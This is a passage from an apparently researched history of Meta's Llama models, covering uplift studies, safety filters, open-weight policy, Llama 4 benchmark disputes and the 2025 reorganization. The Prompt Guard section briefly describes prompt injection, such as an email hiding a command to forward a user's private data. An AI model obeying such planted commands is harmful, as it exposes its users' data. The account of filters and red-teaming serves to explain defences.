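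The Llama team found no significant uplift, either overall or in separate analyses of the 70B and 405B models and of chemical and biological scenarios. It concluded that there was a low risk that the release would make such attacks more likely. Giving the teams search tools and papers strengthened the study, since a real attacker would not have to rely on the model's memory.

The Llama team did not publish the number of participants, so it is hard to tell what the study could have missed. The team wrote that a preliminary study had shown the sample to be large enough, but did not say how large an effect the sample was meant to detect. Each pair produced one plan, so there were half as many results as people, and fewer still for each model or type of weapon. The team also combined the graders' marks into a single score, which might have changed little if Llama had helped a great deal with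 one difficult stage and not with the rest. A written plan also cannot show whether a model would help someone whose experiment keeps failing in a laboratory.

OpenAI had tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild uplift, which was not statistically significant. Some later studies of stronger models found much larger uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one in which 57 novices, working at computers, were about four times as accurate with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. Llama 3 was weaker than these models, so the later results don't show that Meta overlooked a danger in it, but developers can't assume that Meta's 2024 result holds for later open models.

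### Llama Guard and Prompt Guard

Meta trained the 405B chat model to refuse harmful requests and released separate filters to go with it. Llama Guard 3, a version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, classifies prompts, answers or both as safe or unsafe. Its categories include hate, violent crime, privacy, self-harm and weapons capable of mass harm. When the Llama team used it on both prompts and answers in English, forbidden answers fell by 86 percent, but refusals of harmless requests roughly doubled. The filter was weaker in other languages. In Thai, for example, it cut forbidden answers by 51 percent.

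Prompt Guard, a much smaller model with 86 million parameters, screens text for attempts to override a language model's instructions. Some come from the user and try to get the model to ignore its safety training. Others are hidden in a document or web page that the model reads, such as an email containing a command to forward the user's private data. In Meta's tests on unfamiliar examples, Prompt Guard caught 97.5 percent of the direct attempts and 71.4 percent of the hidden ones.

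Both filters are separate from the 405B weights, so whoever runs the model has to download them, connect them to it, and decide what happens when they find a problem. A bank with a customer chatbot has good reason to do this, since the filters protect its customers and its reputation, but a scammer with a private copy of the model has no reason to install filters that would get in his way. The content checks on BlenderBot 3 had the same limitation.

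Wan and colleagues addressed their recommendations to companies that host the model, which can monitor customers and block suspicious requests. When they assessed the risks to applications built on Llama, they assumed the filters were in place because they expected responsible developers to use them. That assumption is reasonable for the bank, but it doesn't apply to the scammer, who can run the model without the filters.

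### Zuckerberg's case for open models

On the day of the 405B release, Zuckerberg published an essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He compared AI models to operating systems. Large companies had developed their own closed versions of Unix, but Linux, which anyone could modify, eventually became the standard. He expected AI to go the same way and predicted that Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry from the next year.

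He argued that developers can fine-tune an open model for their own needs, keep sensitive data on their own machines, and avoid depending on a supplier that might change the model or its terms. He estimated that running the 405B model cost about half as much as using GPT-4o.

The benefits to Meta were partly defensive. Apple's rules for iPhone apps had limited what Meta could build, and Zuckerberg did not want another company to have similar power over Meta's AI products. If Llama became a standard, outsiders would also improve the tools and chips that Meta relied on. Selling access to models is not Meta's main business, so giving them away costs it less than it would cost OpenAI. Zuckerberg also argued that competition was so close that releasing any one model would give away little advantage.

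On safety, he distinguished accidental from deliberate harm. He thought open models should be safer against accidents because more people can examine them. He expected larger institutions to counter deliberate misuse by individuals and small groups, since they would have the same models and far more computing power, and he cited Meta's use of AI to police its social networks. He also proposed judging a model by whether it enables more harm than a quick internet search would, the comparison Meta made in its uplift studies.

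He treated states such as China separately because they have large resources. He argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, because spies could steal the weights, and would mainly disadvantage the United States and its allies. He preferred an open ecosystem led by American companies working closely with their government.

As with Llama 2, outside scrutiny helps more against accidents than against attackers, who won't install a fix. Zuckerberg's answer to attackers is greater computing power. This helps Meta fight spam on Facebook, where it can inspect every post and a few misses do little damage, but it is less help to a small hospital with no security staff. Against a biological weapon, defenders would need vaccines and protective equipment, which take time to make no matter how much computing power they have. If Meta's uplift results are right, this objection matters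 little for the 405B model, but it matters more with each stronger model.

The argument about China is harder to assess. Publishing a model's weights guarantees that everyone gets them, while a closed model's weights might or might not be stolen. But China did not need American weights to produce strong models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in users' ratings in December 2024, and that Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads in summer 2025. Llama's openness therefore did not preserve an American lead among open models, though closing Llama would not have done so either.

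A year after the essay, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had to be careful about what it open-sourced, according to *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (Nolan, 2025). In August 2026 he again argued at length for American open-source AI, according to *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026).

### Downloads and derivative models

Meta used download figures to show that Llama was succeeding. Its *With 10x growth since 2023, Llama is the leading engine of AI* (August 2024) reported almost 350 million downloads from Hugging Face. By December the figure was 650 million, and in March 2025 Meta announced 1 billion, according to Thurrott's *Meta Announces 1 Billion Downloads for its Open-Source Llama AI Models*.

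These figures differ in what they count. The December total included derivatives, which are models other people made from Llama. In May 2025, when the total had reached 1.2 billion, Meta's chief product officer, Chris Cox, said most Hugging Face downloads were of derivatives, according to *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the investment firm BOND. Lambert and Brand excluded derivatives, counted from November 2023 and removed suspicious spikes from the older data. They found 323.7 million Llama downloads by September 2025, when Alibaba's Qwen models overtook Llama, and 476 million by March 2026.

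Even a consistent count of downloads doesn't measure the number of users. Hugging Face records a download whenever a model's files are requested, so an automated test that fetches a model every night adds 365 downloads a year. By May 2026, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B had 20.6 million downloads and the version trained to follow instructions had 3.9 million. Few organizations can run either, and most people who want an assistant would choose the version that follows instructions, so much of the larger figure probably comes from automated or repeated requests.

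Download counts can also miss heavy use, because a company can download a model once and serve millions of customers from its own copy. Meta reported that Shopify was running versions of LLaVA, an image-reading model built on Llama, 40 to 60 million times a day. Cloud companies can measure this kind of use better by counting the tokens their customers process. Meta said usage grew tenfold at some of its largest cloud partners between January and July 2024, but it gave no totals.

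Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, put Llama at 3 percent of all model downloads on the site in March 2025, according to a forum post titled *A diverse and decentralized ecosystem of AI models*. The site also hosts many small models for narrow tasks, so that figure understates Llama's position among language models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, Llama handled 37.4 percent of the open-model text in January 2025 and none by August, though Lambert and Brand had data only for each month's ten most popular models and may have missed some use of Llama.

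Derivatives are better evidence that someone worked with a model, because that person had to change it and upload the result. Meta counted more than 60,000 Llama derivatives on Hugging Face in August 2024 and more than 85,000 in December. In August 2024, Llama was the basis for 44 percent of the new derivatives that Lambert and Brand tracked, its highest share. By February 2026, its share had fallen to 11 percent and Qwen's had risen to 69 percent. These counts include only published models. They leave out any that were kept private, as a hospital might do after fine-tuning Llama on patients' records, or a criminal after training it to write scams.

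## Llama 4: a disappointing release and a withheld flagship

Meta lost its lead among open models to DeepSeek before it released Llama 4. In December 2024, the month Meta released Llama 3.3, DeepSeek released the weights of V3. In January 2025 it followed with R1, a reasoning model (one that writes out long working before it answers). *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) describes the loss of this lead as Meta's real wake-up call. *What to know about Meta's Llama 4 model family* (TechTalks, 2025) attributes a rush of new models from other companies in spring 2025 partly to panic over R1.

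DeepSeek also offered simpler terms under the MIT license, a standard open-source license that sets no limit on a company's users and no rule about naming models built from DeepSeek's. In the April 2025 interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this with Zuckerberg, who replied that Llama's license was not onerous and that the complaints came from open-source purists rather than companies. He said he would reconsider if the license drove people to the other good models now available. Llama could still take in images, which DeepSeek's models could not, but developers who wanted the best open model for text now had a reason to consider other models.

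### Scout and Maverick

On 5 April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a third, Behemoth, which it was still training.

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters active for each token | Experts | Claimed context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 109 billion | 17 billion | 16 | 10 million tokens |
| Maverick | 400 billion | 17 billion | 128 | 1 million tokens |
| Behemoth | Nearly 2 trillion | 288 billion | 16 | Not given |

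These were Meta's first models with a mixture-of-experts design, which it had avoided in Llama 3. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) explains that Maverick alternates ordinary layers, which use all their parameters for every token, with layers that contain 128 separate blocks of parameters, called experts. In the expert layers, each token goes to one of the 128 experts and to a shared expert that processes every token. Maverick therefore uses only 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Scout has far fewer experts, so it is smaller overall, but it uses the same number of parameters per token.

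Computation per token depends on the number of active parameters, so both models need about a quarter as much as Llama 3.3, which uses all 70 billion of its parameters. Memory depends on the total number of parameters. At one byte per parameter, Maverick takes up 400 gigabytes and fits on a server with eight H100 processors. At half a byte per parameter, Scout fits on a single H100.

This suited Meta better than it suited hobbyists, because Meta has plenty of servers and wanted quick answers for its apps. Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4* quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who pointed out that even a compressed Scout was too big for two high-end gaming cards, though it might run on a Mac with a lot of memory. Zuckerberg told Dwarkesh Patel that the 8-billion-parameter model had been the most popular Llama 3. He promised a similarly small Llama 4 within months, and a reasoning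 version at some point. Neither seems to have come out, since *Life After Llama* describes Muse Spark, released in April 2026, as Meta's first AI model in a year.

In Meta's own tests, Maverick beat GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and roughly matched DeepSeek's V3 at reasoning and coding with less than half the active parameters. Independent results were less favorable. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Scout* combines many tests into one index, on which Scout ranked 22nd of 100 models when it came out. Scout's score of 128 equaled that of a Llama 3.1 model from July 2024, presumably the 405-billion-parameter one. If so, Meta had made the same performance much cheaper to run in nine months, but had not improved it.

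### Ten million tokens of context

Meta's most striking claim about Scout was that it could take in 10 million tokens of text at once, enough for about a dozen copies of *War and Peace*. This limit, called the context length, was 128,000 tokens for Llama 3.1.

Meta had trained Scout on contexts of only 256,000 tokens and relied on the model's design to handle longer ones. As evidence that this worked, Meta reported that Scout could find a fact hidden in a long text and could predict computer code across 10 million tokens. A model can do well on the fact-finding test by recognizing the relevant sentence, without following the rest of the text.

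A test from the fiction website Fiction.live is harder because its questions are about things a story implies but does not state. According to Epoch AI, it uses 36 questions about 30 stories, each shortened to several lengths. With 120,000 tokens of text, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6 percent correctly, Maverick 28.1 percent and Scout 15.6 percent, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. Maverick did no better than Llama 3.3. The test is small, but that can hardly explain a gap of more than 60 points. The 120,000 tokens are also just over 1 percent of the length Meta advertised for Scout.

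Few users could have tried the full length anyway. Willison found a note in Meta's sample code that a server with eight H100s could handle up to 1.4 million tokens with Scout. One company hosting Maverick offered only about half of the model's claimed one million tokens.

### Two versions of Maverick

Meta's announcement also advertised a high score on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by the company LMArena. Visitors type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard turns the votes into ratings. On the usual scale, a model rated d points above another should win a share of votes equal to

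1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of the time.

Meta reported a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, which put it second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Many people assumed they could download this version. The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming* reports that researchers then found fine print in which Meta described it as "optimized for conversationality".

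LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental model's answers in them were long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena complained that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers" and said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to please voters.

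LMArena then added the version Meta had released, which came 32nd. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* notes that this version ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. LMArena could check this within days because anyone could download the weights. With a hosted model, outsiders have to trust that the developer gives customers the same version it submits to a leaderboard.

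Zuckerberg told Dwarkesh Patel that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that came near the top of the leaderboard, and that the released version had not been tuned this way. He thought many benchmarks were easy to game and that Meta should judge its models by how people used them in its products. His view is reasonable, but it is also a good reason not to advertise a leaderboard score in a launch announcement.

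Meta also faced the more serious allegation that it had trained Llama 4 on the questions in standard tests. A model trained this way can recall answers instead of working them out. A Meta executive denied manipulating the models to raise their scores, according to Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick*. Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks* reports that others had trouble reproducing Meta's results, and that Ahmad Al-Dahle of Meta blamed differences between the cloud services running the models.

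LeCun later gave a less favorable account to the Financial Times as he left Meta. "Results were fudged a little bit," he said, explaining that the team used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* adds that LeCun had recently said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first LLaMA, so he may have known this only secondhand. His account fits what happened on Chatbot Arena and suggests that Meta did something similar elsewhere. It doesn't support the allegation that Meta trained on test questions, since a company can pick a different model for each test without training any of them on the answers.

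### Private testing on the leaderboard

Later in April, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 models on Chatbot Arena in the month before Llama 4's release. Google had tested 10, the next-highest number. The researchers found another 16 from Meta on LMArena's separate leaderboard for models that read images. Most of the team worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

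They objected that a developer could test many versions and publish only the best score. Ratings depend partly on luck because a limited number of voters judge each model, so the highest of several ratings will on average be inflated by good luck. To show this, the team submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

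LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. It estimated that picking the best of 50 versions would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage would disappear as new votes came in. Eleven points would raise a model's chance of winning from 50 to about 52 percent. Singh and colleagues had used simulations to estimate much larger gains, but their paper is inconsistent, giving about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena probably has the stronger argument about how much luck can add to a score.

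A developer can also gain by finding the version that voters really prefer, and that advantage doesn't fade. LMArena considers such testing a useful service because it helps developers identify their best models. But the version that wins votes may not be the best for other purposes, and Meta itself released a different Maverick from the one voters liked. Testing more versions also brings in more of the public's requests, which developers can use for training. When Singh and colleagues went from testing one version to three, the share of requests they collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent.

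LMArena denied favoring large companies. It said any developer could test as many versions as its system could handle, and that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first replies did not address the incentive to submit dozens of models and publish only one score. LMArena promised to mark a model's score as provisional if the developer had tested more than 10 versions at once. Its September 2025 *Leaderboard Policy* limits the leaderboard to generally available models, which should prevent a repeat of the Maverick episode.

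Nobody outside Meta and LMArena can tell how much private testing helped Maverick, because Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of the 27 models.

### Behemoth

Behemoth was Meta's best chance of fulfilling Zuckerberg's prediction that Llama would lead the industry from 2025. He told Dwarkesh Patel that Behemoth would be "our first model that's sort of at the frontier", although Meta had described Llama 3.1 405B as frontier-level nine months earlier.

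Behemoth had about five times as many parameters as the 405B model, but training it may not have taken much more computation. Meta's training data for Llama 4 contained more than 30 trillion tokens. Counting only its 288 billion active parameters, training Behemoth on 30 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion, or 5.2 × 10²⁵, operations, roughly a third more than the 405B model took.

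Meta used distillation to train Maverick, with Behemoth as the teacher. A language model normally learns from the actual next word in its training text. In distillation, it also learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to all the possible next words, which show, for instance, that "sofa" would have been almost as good as "couch". Meta changed the balance between the two kinds of learning during training and reported substantial improvements in Maverick. Zuckerberg estimated that distillation could capture 90 or 95 percent of a large model's intelligence in a model a tenth of the size. If he is right, Maverick gave the public much of Behemoth's capability, even though Behemoth's weights were not released.

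In Meta's tests, an early version of Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks. But it trailed OpenAI's o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. Anyone could already download R1, which has 671 billion parameters, about a third as many as Behemoth.

Meta never publicly committed to a release date for Behemoth. *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had postponed the release first to June and then to fall or later, because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. In July, according to *Meta's superintelligence lab considers shift to closed AI model*, the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but was holding it back because of poor internal performance.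 Leaders of Meta's new AI division had discussed abandoning it for a closed model.

Patel and colleagues, who write the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, attribute part of the failure to how Behemoth handled long texts, though Meta has not confirmed their explanation. A language model normally uses all the earlier text when it processes a token. To save memory, they write, Meta divided the text into blocks, and in most layers the model could not use the previous block when it processed a token at the start of a new one. This would hurt reasoning in particular, because a long chain of reasoning runs across several blocks.

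They also think Meta made damaging changes partway through training. At first, each expert chose which tokens to process, which spreads the work evenly during training but works badly when the model writes one token at a time. Meta later had each token choose its experts, as most mixture-of-experts models do, and performance dropped. Meta also switched from public web data to text from its own web crawler and had trouble removing duplicates and low-quality text.

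A Meta spokesperson did not comment on Behemoth but said the company would keep releasing leading open models and had never released everything it developed, according to BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*. Meta never released Behemoth's weights. Lockwood's *Llama 4* records the model as aborted. In August 2026, Meta's *Llama 4* page still presented Scout and Maverick.

The reports all give poor performance as the reason Meta held Behemoth back. There is no sign that safety testing was a factor, unlike with the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2.

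### What Meta disclosed about safety

Meta published much less about dangerous capabilities in its Llama 4 announcement than it had in the papers on Llama 3. The announcement gives no results on hacking or on chemical and biological attacks, and it doesn't mention the framework Meta had published in February 2025 for deciding whether a model was too risky to release. The Llama 3 uplift studies had weaknesses, but outsiders could find many of them because Meta had explained its methods.

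The announcement does describe some safety work. Meta filtered the training data, trained the models to follow its content policies, and again offered the Llama Guard and Prompt Guard filters. It also introduced an automated red-teaming system called GOAT, which imitates a moderately skilled attacker over several turns of conversation. This freed human testers to look for new kinds of attack. Meta did not say how often GOAT succeeded against Llama 4.

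The only safeguard figures in the announcement are about political bias. Llama 4 refused fewer than 2 percent of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7 percent for Llama 3.3, and gave answers with a strong political lean about half as often.

Meta could have reasonably argued that releasing Scout and Maverick added little risk. DeepSeek's models were already public and about as capable at text, so attackers would have gained little by switching to Llama. But Meta would still have needed test results to support this argument, and it would not have covered Llama 4's ability to read images, which DeepSeek's models lacked.

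## Meta's 2025 reorganization and its new caution about open source

Two months after the disappointing release of Llama 4, Zuckerberg began to put new people in charge of Meta's AI work. He hired Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old head of the data company Scale AI, and at the end of June 2025 appointed him to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). A month later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. He had been attaching conditions to open releases since early 2024, and he did not write that Meta would stop releasing its best models, though some journalists took him to mean that.

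### Who built the models and who decided to release them

FAIR's researchers built the first LLaMA. On 27 February 2023, three days after Meta announced it, Zuckerberg set up a separate group to put generative AI into Meta's products. This group, led by Ahmad Al-Dahle, developed Llama from the second version on, while FAIR concentrated on longer-term research.

The two groups had different reasons to release a model. FAIR had shared LLaMA so that researchers could study it. The product group was building models for Meta's own apps, and outside businesses could use them too. By July 2025, Llama powered an assistant with more than a billion monthly users, according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025).

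Neither group seems to have had the final say on releases. Zuckerberg described them in interviews as his decision, and he controls most of Meta's voting shares, so anyone who wanted to change the policy in 2025 needed his agreement.

FAIR had meanwhile lost many of the people behind its open models. By May 2025, 11 of the 14 people credited on the LLaMA paper had left Meta. Two of them had helped found Mistral, a French company that also releases open-weight models. Joelle Pineau, who led FAIR and had defended Galactica, announced in April 2025 that she was leaving. These departures weakened the lab, but they didn't stop Meta from releasing weights. These two Mistral founders left before Llama 2 came out, and Meta released three generations of Llama without them.

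### Scale AI and Meta Superintelligence Labs

Scale AI sells labeled data, the examples and judgments that people produce for training AI systems. On 10 June 2025, Fortune (2025) relayed a New York Times report that Meta had picked Wang to lead a new superintelligence lab while it was still negotiating an investment in his company. Meta then bought 49 percent of Scale AI. Notebookcheck puts the price at about $14.3 billion, and MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models* adds that the shares were nonvoting and that the deal valued the company at $29 billion. Since Meta paid so much without gaining control, hiring Wang was probably a large part of its reason for the deal.

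On 30 June Zuckerberg announced MSL and made Wang Meta's first chief AI officer. In an internal memo obtained by Fortune, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "coming into sight" and that he would do what it took for Meta to lead. Meta defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. Fortune thought the idea was still vague and theoretical.

MSL took in FAIR and the teams that had made Llama and Meta's AI products, and added a new lab for the next generation of models. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, took charge of products and applied research. Shengjia Zhao, formerly of OpenAI, became chief scientist. Zuckerberg told investors that research on superintelligence needed "the smallest group that can hold the whole thing in their head", unlike Facebook's recommendation systems, which hundreds or thousands of people can improve at once.

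In August Meta divided MSL into four groups. The new TBD Lab worked on the largest models under Wang, and the others handled long-term research, products and infrastructure. FAIR kept its name but was now part of Wang's division. Notebookcheck reported that Meta had offered some recruits more than $100 million and that there was friction between the newcomers and longtime researchers.

In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from MSL. The cuts affected FAIR and the product and infrastructure groups but spared TBD Lab, the small group developing Meta's strongest models. Wang, who led TBD Lab and had joined Meta that summer, told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. In November LeCun, who had founded FAIR and argued publicly for open models for years, announced that he was leaving to start his own company.

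### The report that Meta might close its next flagship

The first public sign of a change in policy came two weeks after Zuckerberg announced MSL. On 14 July the New York Times reported that a small group of the lab's senior members, including Wang, had talked the week before about abandoning Behemoth, the unreleased Llama 4 flagship, and developing a closed model instead. The Times attributed this to "two people with knowledge of the matter", according to the extract in OODA Loop's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Lab Is Discussing Major A.I. Strategy Changes*. Readers could not tell whether the two sources favored the change or were trying to prevent it.

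The report described a conversation, and the technology writer M.G. Siegler noted that nothing was settled and that Meta seemed to be debating the matter internally. Analytics India Magazine was less careful, writing that the senior staff were "now believed to be developing a closed-source model".

Meta's spokesperson said that the company's position on open source had not changed, promised that it would keep releasing leading open models, and said it expected to continue training a mix of open and closed models. These statements were compatible with the Times report, since Meta could close its flagship model and still release smaller ones that led other open models.

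Dropping Behemoth and making its successor closed were separate decisions, although the report presented them together. Behemoth had performed badly in Meta's tests, and a company might abandon a weak model regardless of its views on openness. Notebookcheck reported that Meta's leaders had also considered licensing other companies' systems, which suggests they were worried about the quality of Meta's products. None of these accounts gives safety as the reason for considering a closed model.

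### The letter of 30 July 2025

Zuckerberg gave a safety reason two weeks later in *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of about 600 words that mentions open source once. He wrote that "superintelligence will raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to reduce them rigorously and be "careful about what we choose to open source". He favored sharing in the sentences just before and after, writing that the benefits of superintelligence should reach the world as broadly as possible and that a free society depends on empowering people.

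Zuckerberg's statement that Meta would be careful about what it open-sources commits the company to very little. He did not identify any of the new safety concerns, say which models he might withhold, or explain how Meta would decide, although in February it had published a framework for judging whether a model was too risky to release. If anything, his statement implies that Meta would still open-source some models.

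In January 2024 Zuckerberg had said Meta's long-term vision was to "build general intelligence, open source it responsibly" and make it widely available, as quoted in Nover's *Why Meta opened up*. In the letter, he instead wanted to share the benefits of superintelligence, and he ended by citing Meta's ability to deliver technology to billions of people through its products. Meta could share those benefits through a hosted assistant without ever publishing any weights.

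Some of the press treated the letter as an announcement that Meta was closing its models. SiliconANGLE's *Zuckerberg outlines Meta's vision for AI superintelligence* (2025) stated that Zuckerberg "will keep superintelligence under proprietary wraps", and Live Science reported that he would no longer release the most powerful systems to the public. Axios (2025) more accurately wrote that Meta could play down its open-source strategy, and Nolan (2025) that it might be preparing to scale back. However, Nolan included AI becoming "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society" among the risks Zuckerberg had in mind. He used that phrase in the paragraph after he mentioned the risks, when discussing the general direction AI might take. Earlier in the letter he had accused others in the industry of wanting to automate all valuable work, so he was probably criticizing competitors rather than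 explaining the danger of open weights.

Siegler summed up the passage as "Bye bye open source" in *A Personal Read of 'Personal Superintelligence'*. He expected Meta to keep saying that nothing had changed, and doubted the safety reason because Meta had dismissed similar warnings when it started releasing Llama. His doubt is fair, but Meta's earlier releases don't prove that Zuckerberg was insincere. A developer can publish a weak model and withhold a much stronger one without contradicting itself, and OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was meant to allow for this.

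Zuckerberg offered only modest evidence that such a model was close. He began the letter by claiming that Meta had seen "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". On a call with investors the same day, he gave the example of teams adapting Llama 4 to build agents that could improve Facebook's algorithm, and said that this was happening "in low volume". An agent that improves a recommendation system isn't necessarily making itself more intelligent. Meta had also already published Llama 4's weights, so if the example was an early warning, other people could already do something similar.

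### What Zuckerberg told investors

On the call, Doug Anmuth, a JPMorgan analyst, asked Zuckerberg how his thinking on open source had changed as Meta pursued superintelligence and sought greater returns on its spending. Zuckerberg replied, "I don't think that our thinking has particularly changed". He said Meta had always released some models and not others, and that he expected it to remain a leader in open source.

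He then raised a concern he had left out of the letter. Some models were becoming too big for most other people to use, he said, and Meta would "wrestle with" whether sharing them was helpful or "really just primarily helping competitors". He mentioned the safety concerns about superintelligence separately.

The point about size is weaker than it looks, because few people could run Llama 3.1 405B either, and Meta released it anyway. Developers who cannot run a very large model every day can still rent enough servers to distill it into a smaller one. Zuckerberg knew this. He had said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025 that "the whole value" of a model like Behemoth was in distilling it.

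The worry about competitors is easier to understand, because the companies best able to use a huge model are those with the most processors, and several of them compete with Meta. Meta was also spending much more on AI. It expected capital expenditure of $66 billion to $72 billion in 2025, about $30 billion more than in 2024, and similar growth in 2026. Its chief financial officer, Susan Li, did not expect generative AI to contribute much revenue in either year, so investors had reason to ask why Meta should give its models away.

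### The conditions he had set in 2024

On 18 April 2024, the day Llama 3 came out, Zuckerberg had told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he strongly favored open source, but added, "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do". He said Meta would not release a model if its abilities changed in some qualitative way and Meta felt that releasing it would be irresponsible.

The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked for an example of such a change. Zuckerberg said this was hard to answer in the abstract, and that the important question was which harmful behaviors Meta could not mitigate. Patel objected that users can remove an open model's mitigations by fine-tuning it. Zuckerberg agreed that this was a problem, but replied that AI concentrated in a single institution might be as dangerous as AI that everyone has, and that he worried more about an untrustworthy government or company having the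 strongest system.

Patel's objection shows that if Meta withholds only models whose dangers it can't mitigate, it must also consider whether each mitigation survives release. A refusal that users can train away would not count, so Meta would have to judge each open model roughly as if it had no safeguards. Zuckerberg did not say that Meta would do this. Patel also wanted Meta to write down in advance which findings would stop a release, as other labs had. Zuckerberg called this a fair point about existential risks, but said that Meta was focusing on more ordinary harms such as fraud and violence. Meta published its framework ten months later.

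Zuckerberg also had commercial conditions. Patel asked whether he would open-source a completely safe model that cost $10 billion to develop. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg said. He said Meta usually opened its infrastructure, such as its server designs, and kept the code of products such as Instagram to itself. The rest of the industry had adopted the server designs, so suppliers made the servers in larger volumes and at lower prices, which saved Meta billions. He thought opening the models could save money too, if outsiders found cheaper ways to run them. But if the model became "more of the product itself", releasing it would be a harder choice, because Meta would be turning its own product into a commodity. He did not think the models had reached that point yet.

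Much of the caution Mark Zuckerberg expressed in July 2025 was not new. He had never promised to release everything, and he had already named safety and Meta's commercial interest as possible reasons to hold a model back. His claim on the investor call that his thinking had not changed much is defensible on those points.

Zuckerberg had become less confident that the conditions for openness would continue to hold. In 2024 he considered a dangerous change in capabilities possible, but was optimistic that Meta could keep releasing its models "for the foreseeable future". In the letter he wrote that superintelligence was now in sight and would raise new safety concerns. His view of competitors had changed more. In the 2024 interview he said that releasing a model gave away no great advantage if others had comparable ones, and he repeated the argument in his essay that July. A year later he told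 investors that releasing a very large model might mostly help Meta's rivals.

Zuckerberg's comments in the 2024 interview also make it harder to argue that he had planned the later change all along. He complained that investors saw open source as a temporary phase before a company made its technology proprietary. He thought they were wrong, because open technology can create many winners.

### Did the new leaders change the policy?

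The timing suggests that they did. Within two weeks of the new lab's founding, its members, including Wang, were discussing a closed flagship. MediaPost describes Wang as the person who drives AI decisions at Meta. In April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that he had indicated that some of Meta's largest new models would stay proprietary. Pineau and LeCun, who might have argued against this, had left.

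Zuckerberg's public statements before Wang arrived also suggest that he was not yet preparing to close Meta's best models. On 29 April 2025, six weeks before the first reports about Wang's new job, he was still defending openness on Patel's podcast. He suspected that some competitors were releasing open models only because of pressure from Meta, and might stop if Meta did. He compared this with Android, Google's phone software, which had started out open and become more closed over time.

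There is also some evidence that the change started earlier. In 2024 Zuckerberg had described conditions in which releasing a model would be harder to justify, and Meta was close to them by 2025, when Meta AI had become a major product that depended on Llama. Behemoth's repeated delays are weaker evidence. Mezha notes that engineers' doubts about the model had been reported in May, before Wang was hired, but those doubts were about whether it was good enough. They explain why Meta didn't release Behemoth, and engineers would have had them even if Meta had meant to open-source its successor.

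The new leaders were not simply opponents of open source. Friedman had run GitHub, where programmers develop much of the world's open-source software, and Wang's division later released open models of its own.

The most plausible explanation is that Llama 4's failure led to both the new leadership and the new caution. It persuaded Zuckerberg to hire Wang and spend much more to catch up, which made a strong model more valuable to keep. Wang's group then proposed a closed flagship to Zuckerberg, who had already described the circumstances in which he might accept one. If so, the new leaders affected when Meta closed a flagship more than whether it would. The evidence is indirect, since neither Meta nor the Times's sources have described how Zuckerberg made the decision. CNN's *Meta just picked a side in a big debate over the future* (2026) dates Meta's focus on a closed model, the future Muse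 Spark, to late 2025, several months after Zuckerberg told investors that little had changed.

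## Muse Spark: withheld in April 2026, opened in October

Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, on 8 April 2026. People could use it through Meta's assistant, Meta AI, but could not download the weights. In August Meta opened a much smaller relative, Muse Glimmer. On 12 October it launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Three days later Meta published the weights of an updated Muse Spark.

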